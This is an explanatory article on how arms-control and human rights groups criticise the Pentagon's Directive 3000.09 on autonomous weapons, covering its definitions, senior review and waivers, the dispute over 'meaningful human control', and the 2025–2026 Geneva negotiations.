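# Criticism of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy by arms-control advocates

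## What is the Pentagon's policy, and who objects to it?

The U.S. Department of Defense, or Pentagon, governs weapons that can select and attack targets on their own through an internal policy, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". The department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Human rights and arms-control groups have criticized it since it was issued, arguing that its key terms are vague, that officials can waive its main safeguard, and that an internal policy is no substitute for law. Pentagon officials and their defenders reply that the policy sets a high bar and that many people misread it. Governments have meanwhile discussed international rules in Geneva. In November 2026, they agreed to further talks but made no firm commitment to restrain such weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations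 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Three kinds of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". To engage a target is to attack it. The Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, fits this definition. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon adviser on AI policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained how it works in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). The drone circles over an area for up to nine hours, and when it detects emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, it homes in on the source and attacks. People choose the area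 and the library, but not the particular radar. The Harpy doesn't need machine learning to do this, and the definition doesn't mention machine learning.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target that a person has identified. Software in these systems may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot, and steer the munition as it nears the target, provided the operator still decides what to attack.

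An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive treats this as a subset of autonomous weapons. The familiar example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, published in April 2013, compared such defenses to this category. Outside the Pentagon, people often say that semi-autonomous weapons have a human "in the loop", supervised ones have a human "on the loop", and unsupervised ones are "out of the loop".

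In practice the categories are harder to separate, partly because a weapon's category depends on how a military intends to use it as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the defense company Anduril. The drones could plausibly pass for autonomous weapons, since they can recognize and track targets and coordinate with one another. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack, which made them semi-autonomous in use.

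The phrase "specific target group" was also unclear, because the 2012 directive did not define it. Under the 2023 definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. So a drone sent to find and destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model. In an annotated edition of the 2023 directive, Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, called this the revision's most significant clarification (Scharre 2023, in *NOTEWORTHY*). One hard case, from Just Security, is a drone swarm launched against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

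### What the directive requires

The policy's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let the people who command and operate them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has not defined "appropriate", and most critics would prefer a standard of "meaningful human control", under which people understand the weapon, limit where, when and against what it acts, and can intervene. A separate provision requires the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and to obey the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

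Certain autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review, on top of the legal and technical checks that the Pentagon applies more widely. It happens twice:

- Before formal development, which starts roughly when a program has matured its technology and completed a preliminary design review, the approval of three officials is necessary: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
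- Before fielding, meaning before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research and engineering chief. The other two officials decide again.

Before development, the officials examine designs and plans. They verify, among other things, that the weapon can complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or request further input from an operator. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they check that the weapon has been shown to allow for human judgment and has been tested under realistic conditions, that engineers can quickly reprogram its software if it behaves in unintended ways, and that the legal review is complete. A working group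 set up in 2023 advises the officials but has no vote. Several classes of weapon, including semi-autonomous ones, are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for "urgent military need".

The directive applies only to the Department of Defense. It does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which has used armed drones extensively. Nor does it cover police forces or border agencies, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out when the 2023 text appeared. A defense directive can only bind defense bodies, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged in 2013, so the complaint is about the lack of a policy for the U.S. government as a whole. Within the Pentagon, the directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as laser-guided ones.

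### From 2012 to the 2023 revision

On November 19, 2012, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, which called for a preemptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Two days later Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the first policy on such weapons that any country had announced.

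The Pentagon must renew, replace or cancel its directives within ten years. Human Rights Watch says the Pentagon reissued this one in 2017 for another five years without substantive change. The official copy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), supports this account, because its "Change 1" of May 8, 2017 updated only organizational titles and references.

The Pentagon's revised directive took effect on January 25, 2023. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for it, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. He said one aim was to make sure that people inside and outside the Pentagon understood the directive in the same way. Critics did not dispute that little had changed, and Human Rights Watch (2023) faulted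 the new text for keeping the old ambiguities and waiver.

The 2012 text required weapons to complete their attacks within a timeframe that matched the commander's intentions, and the revision added the same requirement for the geographic area. Scharre concluded that the Pentagon cannot now field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and space. The revision also applied the department's ethical principles for AI to these weapons, and it required a new senior review when changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets take it outside the earlier approval.

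The Pentagon replaced "human operator" with "operator" in its definitions, but the new glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so a machine cannot fill the role. The change has therefore attracted more attention than it deserves. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article critical of parts of the revision, singles it out in its abstract.

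In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again, within 90 days, and review it every year.

### No ban, and no "human in the loop"

The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as Horowitz said at the 2023 briefing. The Congressional Research Service was still correcting news reports to the contrary in March 2026. The directive also does not require a "human in the loop," a phrase that, as Allen noted in 2022, appears nowhere in Pentagon policy.

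Many people, including some military officers, have believed that the policy requires a human to take part in decisions to attack. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorize an attack. Allen called him "simply wrong". The directive permits the kind of weapon Pelini was discussing and exempts it from senior review. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said a human must take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human. Allen counts this as the same mistake, but it is less clearly one, because Murray was describing his own limit, which he said he thought was "well within our current policies". The news outlet that reported the remark presented that limit as official policy.

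Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, found in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that the confusion led some leaders inside the department to treat the review process as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. Kahn also blamed Human Rights Watch for spreading a false picture outside the department. The charge has some substance, since the organization's 2013 review called the directive "in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons", with the possibility of waivers, and credited the Pentagon with recognizing a basic requirement that a human be in the loop for lethal force.

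The layout of the 2012 text helps explain the error. It listed three permitted uses. Semi-autonomous weapons could apply lethal force. Human-supervised weapons could defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but could not select people as targets. Fully autonomous weapons could use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment. Anything outside the list needed approval from three senior officials. Human Rights Watch took the list as the rule and the approval as a waiver. The Pentagon's defenders read the policy as a way to sort weapons between ordinary procedures and a harder one.

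The defenders have the stronger argument, because approval under the policy is not an exception to it. But Kahn goes too far in writing that the 2012 directive placed no restrictions on development or use. Requiring three officials to approve a weapon twice, against a list of conditions, is a restriction. Kahn also suggests that the misreading helped start the campaign against killer robots, which can be only partly true, because *Losing Humanity* had demanded a ban before the directive came out.

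By 2023 Human Rights Watch had stopped reading the policy as a moratorium. In its review of the revised version, it correctly objected that the Pentagon prohibits no autonomous weapon outright, so its later criticisms do not depend on its earlier mistake.

### The critics and what they want

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic have followed the directive most closely, and their demands have changed. In 2013 they wanted the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons outright and lead other states toward a global ban, though they did not mean this to cover defensive systems like the Phalanx. By 2023 they wanted to prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest so that nobody can use them without such control. They want these rules in both American law and a treaty. They also want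 the Pentagon to conduct the reviews openly and limit the use of waivers, which it could do without giving up any weapon.

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded in 2012. It wants a legally binding instrument. By its count, 130 countries support one, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Kahn says the coalition seeks a total ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, a member, lists the coalition among the bodies that have endorsed, in whole or in part, the mixture of prohibitions and regulations.

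The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organization with a special role in the law of armed conflict. It is bound to neutrality and does not campaign against any one country's armed forces. According to Human Rights Watch, the ICRC considers a new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions necessary, urgent and achievable. This conflicts with Washington's preference for voluntary commitments, but the ICRC addresses its case to all states.

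Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, raised concerns about the 2023 text by email to Human Rights Watch. His points are about procedure and wording more than prohibition. They include the need for clarity about who decides whether a weapon requires review, and a worry that more specific procedures may speed up the development of autonomous weapons.

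Individual scholars differ even more widely. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics and AI at the University of Sheffield, argued that most of the possible failures listed in the directive, which range from coding errors to enemy jamming, are beyond a developer's control and so "show the weakness of the whole enterprise". Allen, writing before the revision, also criticized the directive, but he wanted it updated and better explained so that officers would stop thinking it prohibits things it does not.

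## Is "human judgment" a weaker standard than "meaningful human control"?

Critics think a weapon could meet the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" even if nobody had much control over what it attacked.

Critics start with the word "appropriate", which the directive doesn't define. Within days of the first version's release, the political scientist Charli Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the phrase "leaves a lot open to interpretation". Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that neither version makes clear who will decide what the word means. That objection is a little unfair, because when a weapon goes through senior review, the reviewing officials decide whether it allows for human judgment. But they have no published standard for deciding this, and exempt weapons don't go through this review.

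The phrase also leaves open when people must exercise their judgment. A commander could do so once, by choosing to launch, and have no further part in what the weapon does. American diplomats have more or less confirmed this reading in Geneva, where the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper submitted there, explains that the requirement reflects "a deliberate decision to permit" weapons whose programming makes targeting "decisions". *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, attacking specific targets that the operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon.

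Critics prefer "control" because, according to Human Rights Watch, it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. For example, someone who realizes that an attack has become a mistake but can't stop it has judgment but not control.

### The word that disappeared in 2023

The 2012 directive called for weapons robust enough to minimize failures that could lead to unintended attacks or to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 revision dropped those words, along with other references to control. At a briefing for civil society groups that January, an unnamed Pentagon official said the department had removed the word "control" "for technical accuracy", according to Human Rights Watch. The official said the term had raised questions about its meaning and how it differed from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to focus on the continuing requirement for human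 judgment.

This explanation fits the deleted passage badly. Losing a weapon to "unauthorized parties" means that an enemy or a hacker has taken it over, which has little to do with a commander's judgment about whether to attack. The deletion also doesn't show that the Pentagon weakened a duty to keep people in control of attacks, because the passage never imposed one. The revised directive repeats the department's AI principles, which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. That ability is a form of control, at least over malfunctions, even though the directive doesn't call it that. The deletion is better evidence that Washington firmly resists using the word "control."

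### What "meaningful human control" asks for

Article 36, a British nonprofit that helped found Stop Killer Robots, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted human control over each attack. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) summarizes the group's requirements. The people involved need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects of the attack. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

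Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford, and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, developed the idea of meaningful human control in a 2016 briefing paper for the Geneva talks, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They began from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. They concluded that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that users should know the purpose of the attack, how the weapon works and the surroundings it will operate in. They also concluded that a person should act while that information is still current, and that there should be some means of timely intervention, though another system could provide it.

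Roff and Moyes tied these conditions to the "attack", the unit at which the law of armed conflict requires commanders to take precautions. In their view, approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks within it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They admitted that nobody has settled how far apart the targets of one attack may be or how long it may last. If militaries counted a day of hunting for targets across a province as a single attack, one decision would cover all of it. They wanted the requirement of human control partly to keep militaries from stretching the term this way.

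The most practical version comes from Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They traced the difficulty to the way these weapons work. Something in the environment triggers the attack, so the user doesn't know or choose exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. They recommended a combination of controls:

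- **Use of the weapon:** limits on its targets and tasks, on how long and how widely it operates, and on its effects, with ways to deactivate it or make it fail safely.
- **Environment:** using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates.
- **Human-machine interaction:** letting a user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

They argued that to comply with the law, a user needs "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and the ability to limit them. Weapons that target people may need further constraints for ethical reasons.

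Meaningful human control does not require a person to fire every shot. Roff later complained, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, that people kept misreading the concept as a demand for physical control, when it had always meant the processes and rules by which people govern the use of weapons. Human Rights Watch's mention of a "physical act" shows how easily the misreading arises.

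### The American reply

The United States argued in 2018 that the goal should be to ensure that force matches the intentions of commanders and operators. It said control can serve that aim but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". An operator might control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by "reflexively pressing a button" whenever the machine recommended a strike. Automation might free the operator from basic tasks and leave more time to understand the wider situation.

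More manual control can also reduce accuracy. The Phalanx gun and the Patriot air-defense system hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The paper also cites a non-weapon example, an Air Force system that takes over a plane about to fly into the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed. The United States therefore calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. An American delegate added in a later Geneva statement, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), that the law of armed conflict does not require "human control" as such. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions.

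The point about accuracy is sound for missile defense, but Patriot is an awkward example. Horowitz and Scharre noted that it mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq War in 2003, killing the pilots. In the same 2018 paper, the United States acknowledged such accidents and concluded that operators need better training and must follow procedures. That is reasonable, but it implies that people must understand the machine well enough to know when not to trust it, which is much of what Roff and Moyes ask for.

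The button example doesn't distinguish the two standards either, since Roff and Moyes had already used it to show what meaningful control rules out. The American argument works best against a demand for manual control, which some campaigners came close to making. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting any attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that people have never been able to call back a thrown rock.

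They also warned that "meaningful", left undefined, could become an "empty platitude". *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, an article on how militaries work in practice, says in its abstract that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Even Article 36 (2016) presented its phrase as a way to structure debate. Horowitz and Scharre proposed their own definition of meaningful human control, under which people make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful, and have training and a well-tested weapon that give them effective control. Both have worked on the directive at the Pentagon, and their definition is close to what the directive already asks for.

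Roff reached a similar conclusion from the other side, arguing in 2016 that the two phrases are "essentially saying the same thing". Neither phrase is clearly stronger on its own, but their supporters attach different policies to them. Boulanin and colleagues want limits on targets, time and place to inform whatever rules states agree on, while the Pentagon leaves most of those limits to its own officials and commanders.

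### One munition, two launches

A commander might launch a loitering munition like the radar-hunting Harpy into a square two kilometers on each side, around an air-defense site that scouts saw that morning. It searches for ten minutes, and no civilians are nearby. In a second launch, it searches for the same types of radar for six hours over 5,000 square kilometers of towns and countryside. By the crude measure of area multiplied by time, the second search is 45,000 times larger.

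The munition is autonomous under the directive in both cases, and the draft under discussion in Geneva would cover it too. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks said in September 2026 that a weapon still fits the draft's description if people specify only a category of targets and the system chooses among them.

Both standards appear to permit the first launch. The United States has compared using a weapon confined to an area that is a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, to firing artillery at that area. It also accepts using distinctive radar signals to recognize targets. Roff and Moyes do not discuss this case, but it probably passes their test because the commander knows the place, the information is recent and the munition has little time to encounter anything unexpected. The robot arms committee's 2014 wording would forbid this launch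 unless the operator could call the munition back.

The two standards differ on the second launch. The directive requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended, but it caps neither, so the munition complies if the commander intended six hours and 5,000 square kilometers. It is a fairly safe inference that the Pentagon's standard could permit this launch, provided the commander could still judge it lawful. That condition is serious. The United States gave the example of a ceasefire that makes an already authorized attack "unintended". If the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in the fourth hour, a munition without a radio link could still attack in the fifth.

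Roff and Moyes wrote that a wider area and a longer time are likely to reduce a commander's ability to predict outcomes. This suggests they would reject the second launch over towns unless the commander kept receiving current information and could intervene. They might accept it elsewhere. Under the scheme Boulanin and colleagues proposed, a long search could be acceptable over a stretch of sea with no civilian ships. Neither group set a limit in hours or kilometers.

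In this example the American standard is weaker on its face, because it requires only that the attack match what the commander intended, while the critics also ask whether the commander could foresee the result. American officials could answthat the law already requires foresight, because a commander who cannot foresee the effects of an attack cannot lawfully judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. The two standards might produce the same decisions if every commander applied the law strictly, but the critics worry about commanders who do not or who have no time to.

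### When approval becomes a formality

Speed may be the harder test for both standards. Saxon (2016) argued in *A human touch* that faster autonomous technology, and the pressure to exploit its military advantage, would eventually make the "appropriate levels" standard "ineffective and irrelevant".

Much of the recent debate concerns software that recommends targets. This software is not an autonomous weapon when a person approves the target and a separate weapon carries out the strike. But its use shows whether people still exercise judgment when they approve recommendations that arrive quickly.

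*Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, discusses the best-known case, Israel's Lavender system. It says that Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets early in the Gaza war, that operators often spent only twenty seconds on each, and that the reported error rate was 10 percent. At that pace, one operator could approve 180 targets in an hour, about 18 of them wrongly. These are reported figures about another country's forces, and the article concedes that the systems and rules in Gaza differ markedly from American doctrine. If the figures are right, though, operators were giving the kind of reflexive approval that the United States said in 2018 involves "little, if any" judgment.

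In 2026 the argument extended to American operations against Iran. Witnesses told Congress on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A deadly strike on a school in Iran had already raised concerns about the Pentagon's push to use AI in targeting. AI's growing role in military work is well established, but the claims that officers approved targets in Iran without real scrutiny, or that software led to the school strike, are allegations. A general warning about human approval does not prove them. Investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what the officers knew and how carefully they checked.

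Human judgment does not guarantee a good decision either. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalled authorizing fire as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have flagged contradictions in the information, but still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat. Ramos believes autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. This position supports the American claim that the right level of human involvement depends on the setting, and the critics' claim that in some settings it has to be high.

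Requiring "control" would not prevent hurried approval any better than requiring "judgment" if the rule did not address workload. The Lieber Institute article proposes safeguards that would do more to prevent it, including minimum review protocols and stricter control over high-risk functions. Without them, the article warns, the flexible American standard could become "more formal than substantive".

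### The compromise phrase in Geneva

States at the Geneva talks tried to combine the two ideas. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It spelled out that phrase with measures much like those of the ICRC and SIPRI. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can carry out on its own. They should also ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. The commander in the second launch would therefore be expected to narrow the search, but the draft gives no figures and says only that states "should" take these measures.

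A group of states had already noted "growing convergence" around the phrase in their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Human Rights Watch was willing to accept it, saying that the draft's description of these systems mattered more than the term. But it wanted an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control, and it wanted states to restore a deleted line requiring a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible. Stop Killer Robots (2026) kept to the older phrase, arguing that real accountability requires meaningful human control. On September 1, in the final week of the talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one.

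The United States rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute article. American delegates argued that existing law does not require a fixed standard of control, and that their wording better reflects the flexible standard in Pentagon policy. Good faith concerns a commander's honesty and care concerns the commander's conduct, but neither requires that anyone be able to stop the weapon.

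The experts adopted a final report by consensus on September 4. Before the adoption, Turkey's delegate referred to its language as "control and human judgment", a word order in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". The delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that these references create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia said that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide what form it takes. Russia therefore accepts the word "control", which the United States rejects, but leaves its meaning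 as open as the Pentagon leaves the meaning of "appropriate".

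## Do the directive's reviews restrain anything?

Senior review is the main thing the directive adds to the checks that every American weapon goes through. Whether the policy restrains anyone therefore depends largely on which weapons reach that review. The 2023 text from the Department of Defense sorts them with a series of questions:

1. Is the weapon autonomous? A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous.
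2. Is it exempt? The directive exempts four groups:
   - semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
   - supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking equipment (such as incoming missiles) in a sudden or massed attack;
   - supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only equipment;
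   - weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.
3. Does an earlier approval cover it? An approval lapses if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what officials approved.
4. Do all three responsible officials approve, before development and again before fielding?
5. If there is an "urgent military need", has the deputy secretary of defense waived the review? Any of the reviewing officials can request this.

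The service or agency developing a weapon submits it for review, so in practice it decides first whether the weapon needs one. The program has to document any exemption and can ask the Pentagon's working group for advice, but the directive doesn't require the group to check that decision. Human Rights Watch and Klare therefore had reason to ask for more clarity about who decides.

Horowitz (2025) explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the review doesn't cover research, prototyping or experiments. Engineers may therefore have built and tried a weapon before senior officials first look at its design. But calling the weapon a prototype doesn't exempt it from the later review, because the directive counts a prototype as fielded once it enters operational use.

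### Three designs

| Design | Category | Senior review? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A homing munition sent at one vehicle that an operator has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No | Adding a mode in which it selects its own targets |
| A munition that searches an area and attacks any vehicle of a given model | Autonomous | Yes, twice | Having an operator choose each vehicle or a particular formation |
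| A supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | Letting it fire at people, or removing the operator's ability to stop it |

A stop button would not exempt the searching munition, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense.

But "defending" can be interpreted broadly. In 2023 the directive added an exemption from senior review for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a robot dog carrying supplies could now have an autonomous cannon without senior approval. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them as long as it did not target humans, even though tanks usually have people inside. The directive's wording supports this worry, because it exempts weapons that protect crewed vehicles only when they intercept sudden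 or massed attacks, but sets no such limit on weapons that protect uncrewed ones.

The revision also exempted networked defenses, in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon may keep firing when the network fails and its remote operator can't see what is happening. That reading is doubtful because the directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop it even during a failure, and it lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. A weapon that keeps firing after jamming cuts off its operator doesn't clearly meet that definition.

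### The semi-autonomous route

Some critics think the easiest way past the review is to call a weapon semi-autonomous. The physicist Mark Gubrud (2015) argued this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, citing the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was then entering production. A video by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, showed the missile steering around unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet and identifying the ship it would attack, all without contact with a human decision maker. In 2013 Gubrud asked officials at a Pentagon robotics event whether the missile was autonomous and got no answer. A *New York Times* reporter later confirmed that the Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous, which exempted it from senior review.

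Gubrud objected that the directive left open how a person selects a target. If naming a type of target is enough, a weapon can search for targets by itself and still count as semi-autonomous. The 2023 revision partly closed this gap by specifying that naming a general type, such as a model of tank, is not enough. The directive also requires commanders to get approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that would need it. But a missile sent after one particular ship still appears to count as semi-autonomous, even if it has to search for the ship and tell it apart from others.

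Scharre and Horowitz replied to Gubrud that the test should be whether a person has decided which target to attack. They pointed out that homing torpedoes were already following propeller noise in the Second World War. Gubrud would instead call any weapon autonomous if it operates without further human intervention. That rule is easier to apply, but it would cover many homing missiles already in service. Gubrud accepted this and proposed listing the weapons that a treaty would allow, so much of the argument would then be about which weapons to list.

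A newer problem is software that directs many weapons at once. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile, even though the software commanding it may soon choose the targets. They want the definition to cover that software, though they also want the military to field it faster. The current wording may already apply to some of these cases. An operator must be a person, so a drone that attacks a target chosen only by software does not fit the semi-autonomous category. But the directive applies only to weapon systems, and it is unclear whether a program that commands many weapons would count as one.

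### Waivers and the missing record

Human Rights Watch objects that officials can waive the review. The directive doesn't define the urgency that would justify a waiver or limit how long one lasts. But the deputy secretary can waive only the senior review and its list of conditions. The requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment appear elsewhere in the directive and still apply.

Congress has since added an outside check. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement also applies to any successor directive, so the Pentagon can't end it by replacing the policy. But lawmakers may learn of a waiver only after it is issued, and the section gives them no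 power to block it.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often officials conduct or waive reviews. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, according to Breaking Defense. The outlet said this could mean that no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or that any that did had received a waiver. Scharre also suggested that the 2012 version of the directive didn't explain how to start a review or whom to ask.

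By January 2023 officials had become less forthcoming, and one told civil society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons. In August a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said "We have started that [3000.09] process" but suggested that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). So some reviews were probably under way. No official seems to have publicly named a reviewed weapon since, or said whether the reviewers have ever refused one. Congress may know more, because the 2025 defense act called for reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act added legal reviews to those reports.

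The secrecy of the reviews is a better ground for criticism than the lack of reviews before 2019, which could mean either that the policy deterred every proposal or that every program sidestepped it. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviews are strict or lenient without knowing what officials have rejected or sent back for more testing.

### Disputed wording, and exports

Human Rights Watch also criticized the 2023 changes to the wording, including a new definition of "unintended engagements", the accidents that the directive's tests are supposed to prevent. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the Pentagon would no longer try to avoid damage to civilian infrastructure that in turn harmed civilians.

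This criticism mostly fails because the group cuts its quotation of the new definition short. The rest of the sentence adds "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A Pentagon official said the department had wanted to broaden the definition, which is plausible because a shot at the wrong person now counts even if it misses.

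Klare noticed that the phrase "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the revision and never in the original. Testing must now provide sufficient confidence that weapons are robust, whereas the old procedures were meant to "ensure" it. The new phrase is weaker, but the old goal was only to ensure that weapons were "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", and Horowitz says some accidents are inevitable with any weapon. The directive also gives no figure for acceptable risk, which is a bigger gap. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

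The directive also permits exports under the Pentagon's existing procedures for protecting technology and disclosing it to foreign governments. Human Rights Watch objects that the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country. That objection holds even though these sales still need approval, because the directive doesn't require a foreign buyer to apply the American standard of human judgment.

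### Moratorium, permission or checklist

In 2013 Human Rights Watch read the directive as a moratorium, but Gubrud read it as permission. He said it instructed the Pentagon to develop and use these weapons, attached some precautions, and gave the semi-autonomous ones a "green light". His reading fits the text better, because officials can approve an autonomous weapon whenever they believe it meets the criteria. But he underrates the checks on semi-autonomous weapons, which must still pass testing and legal review. By 2023 other campaigners had moved toward Gubrud's view. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint".

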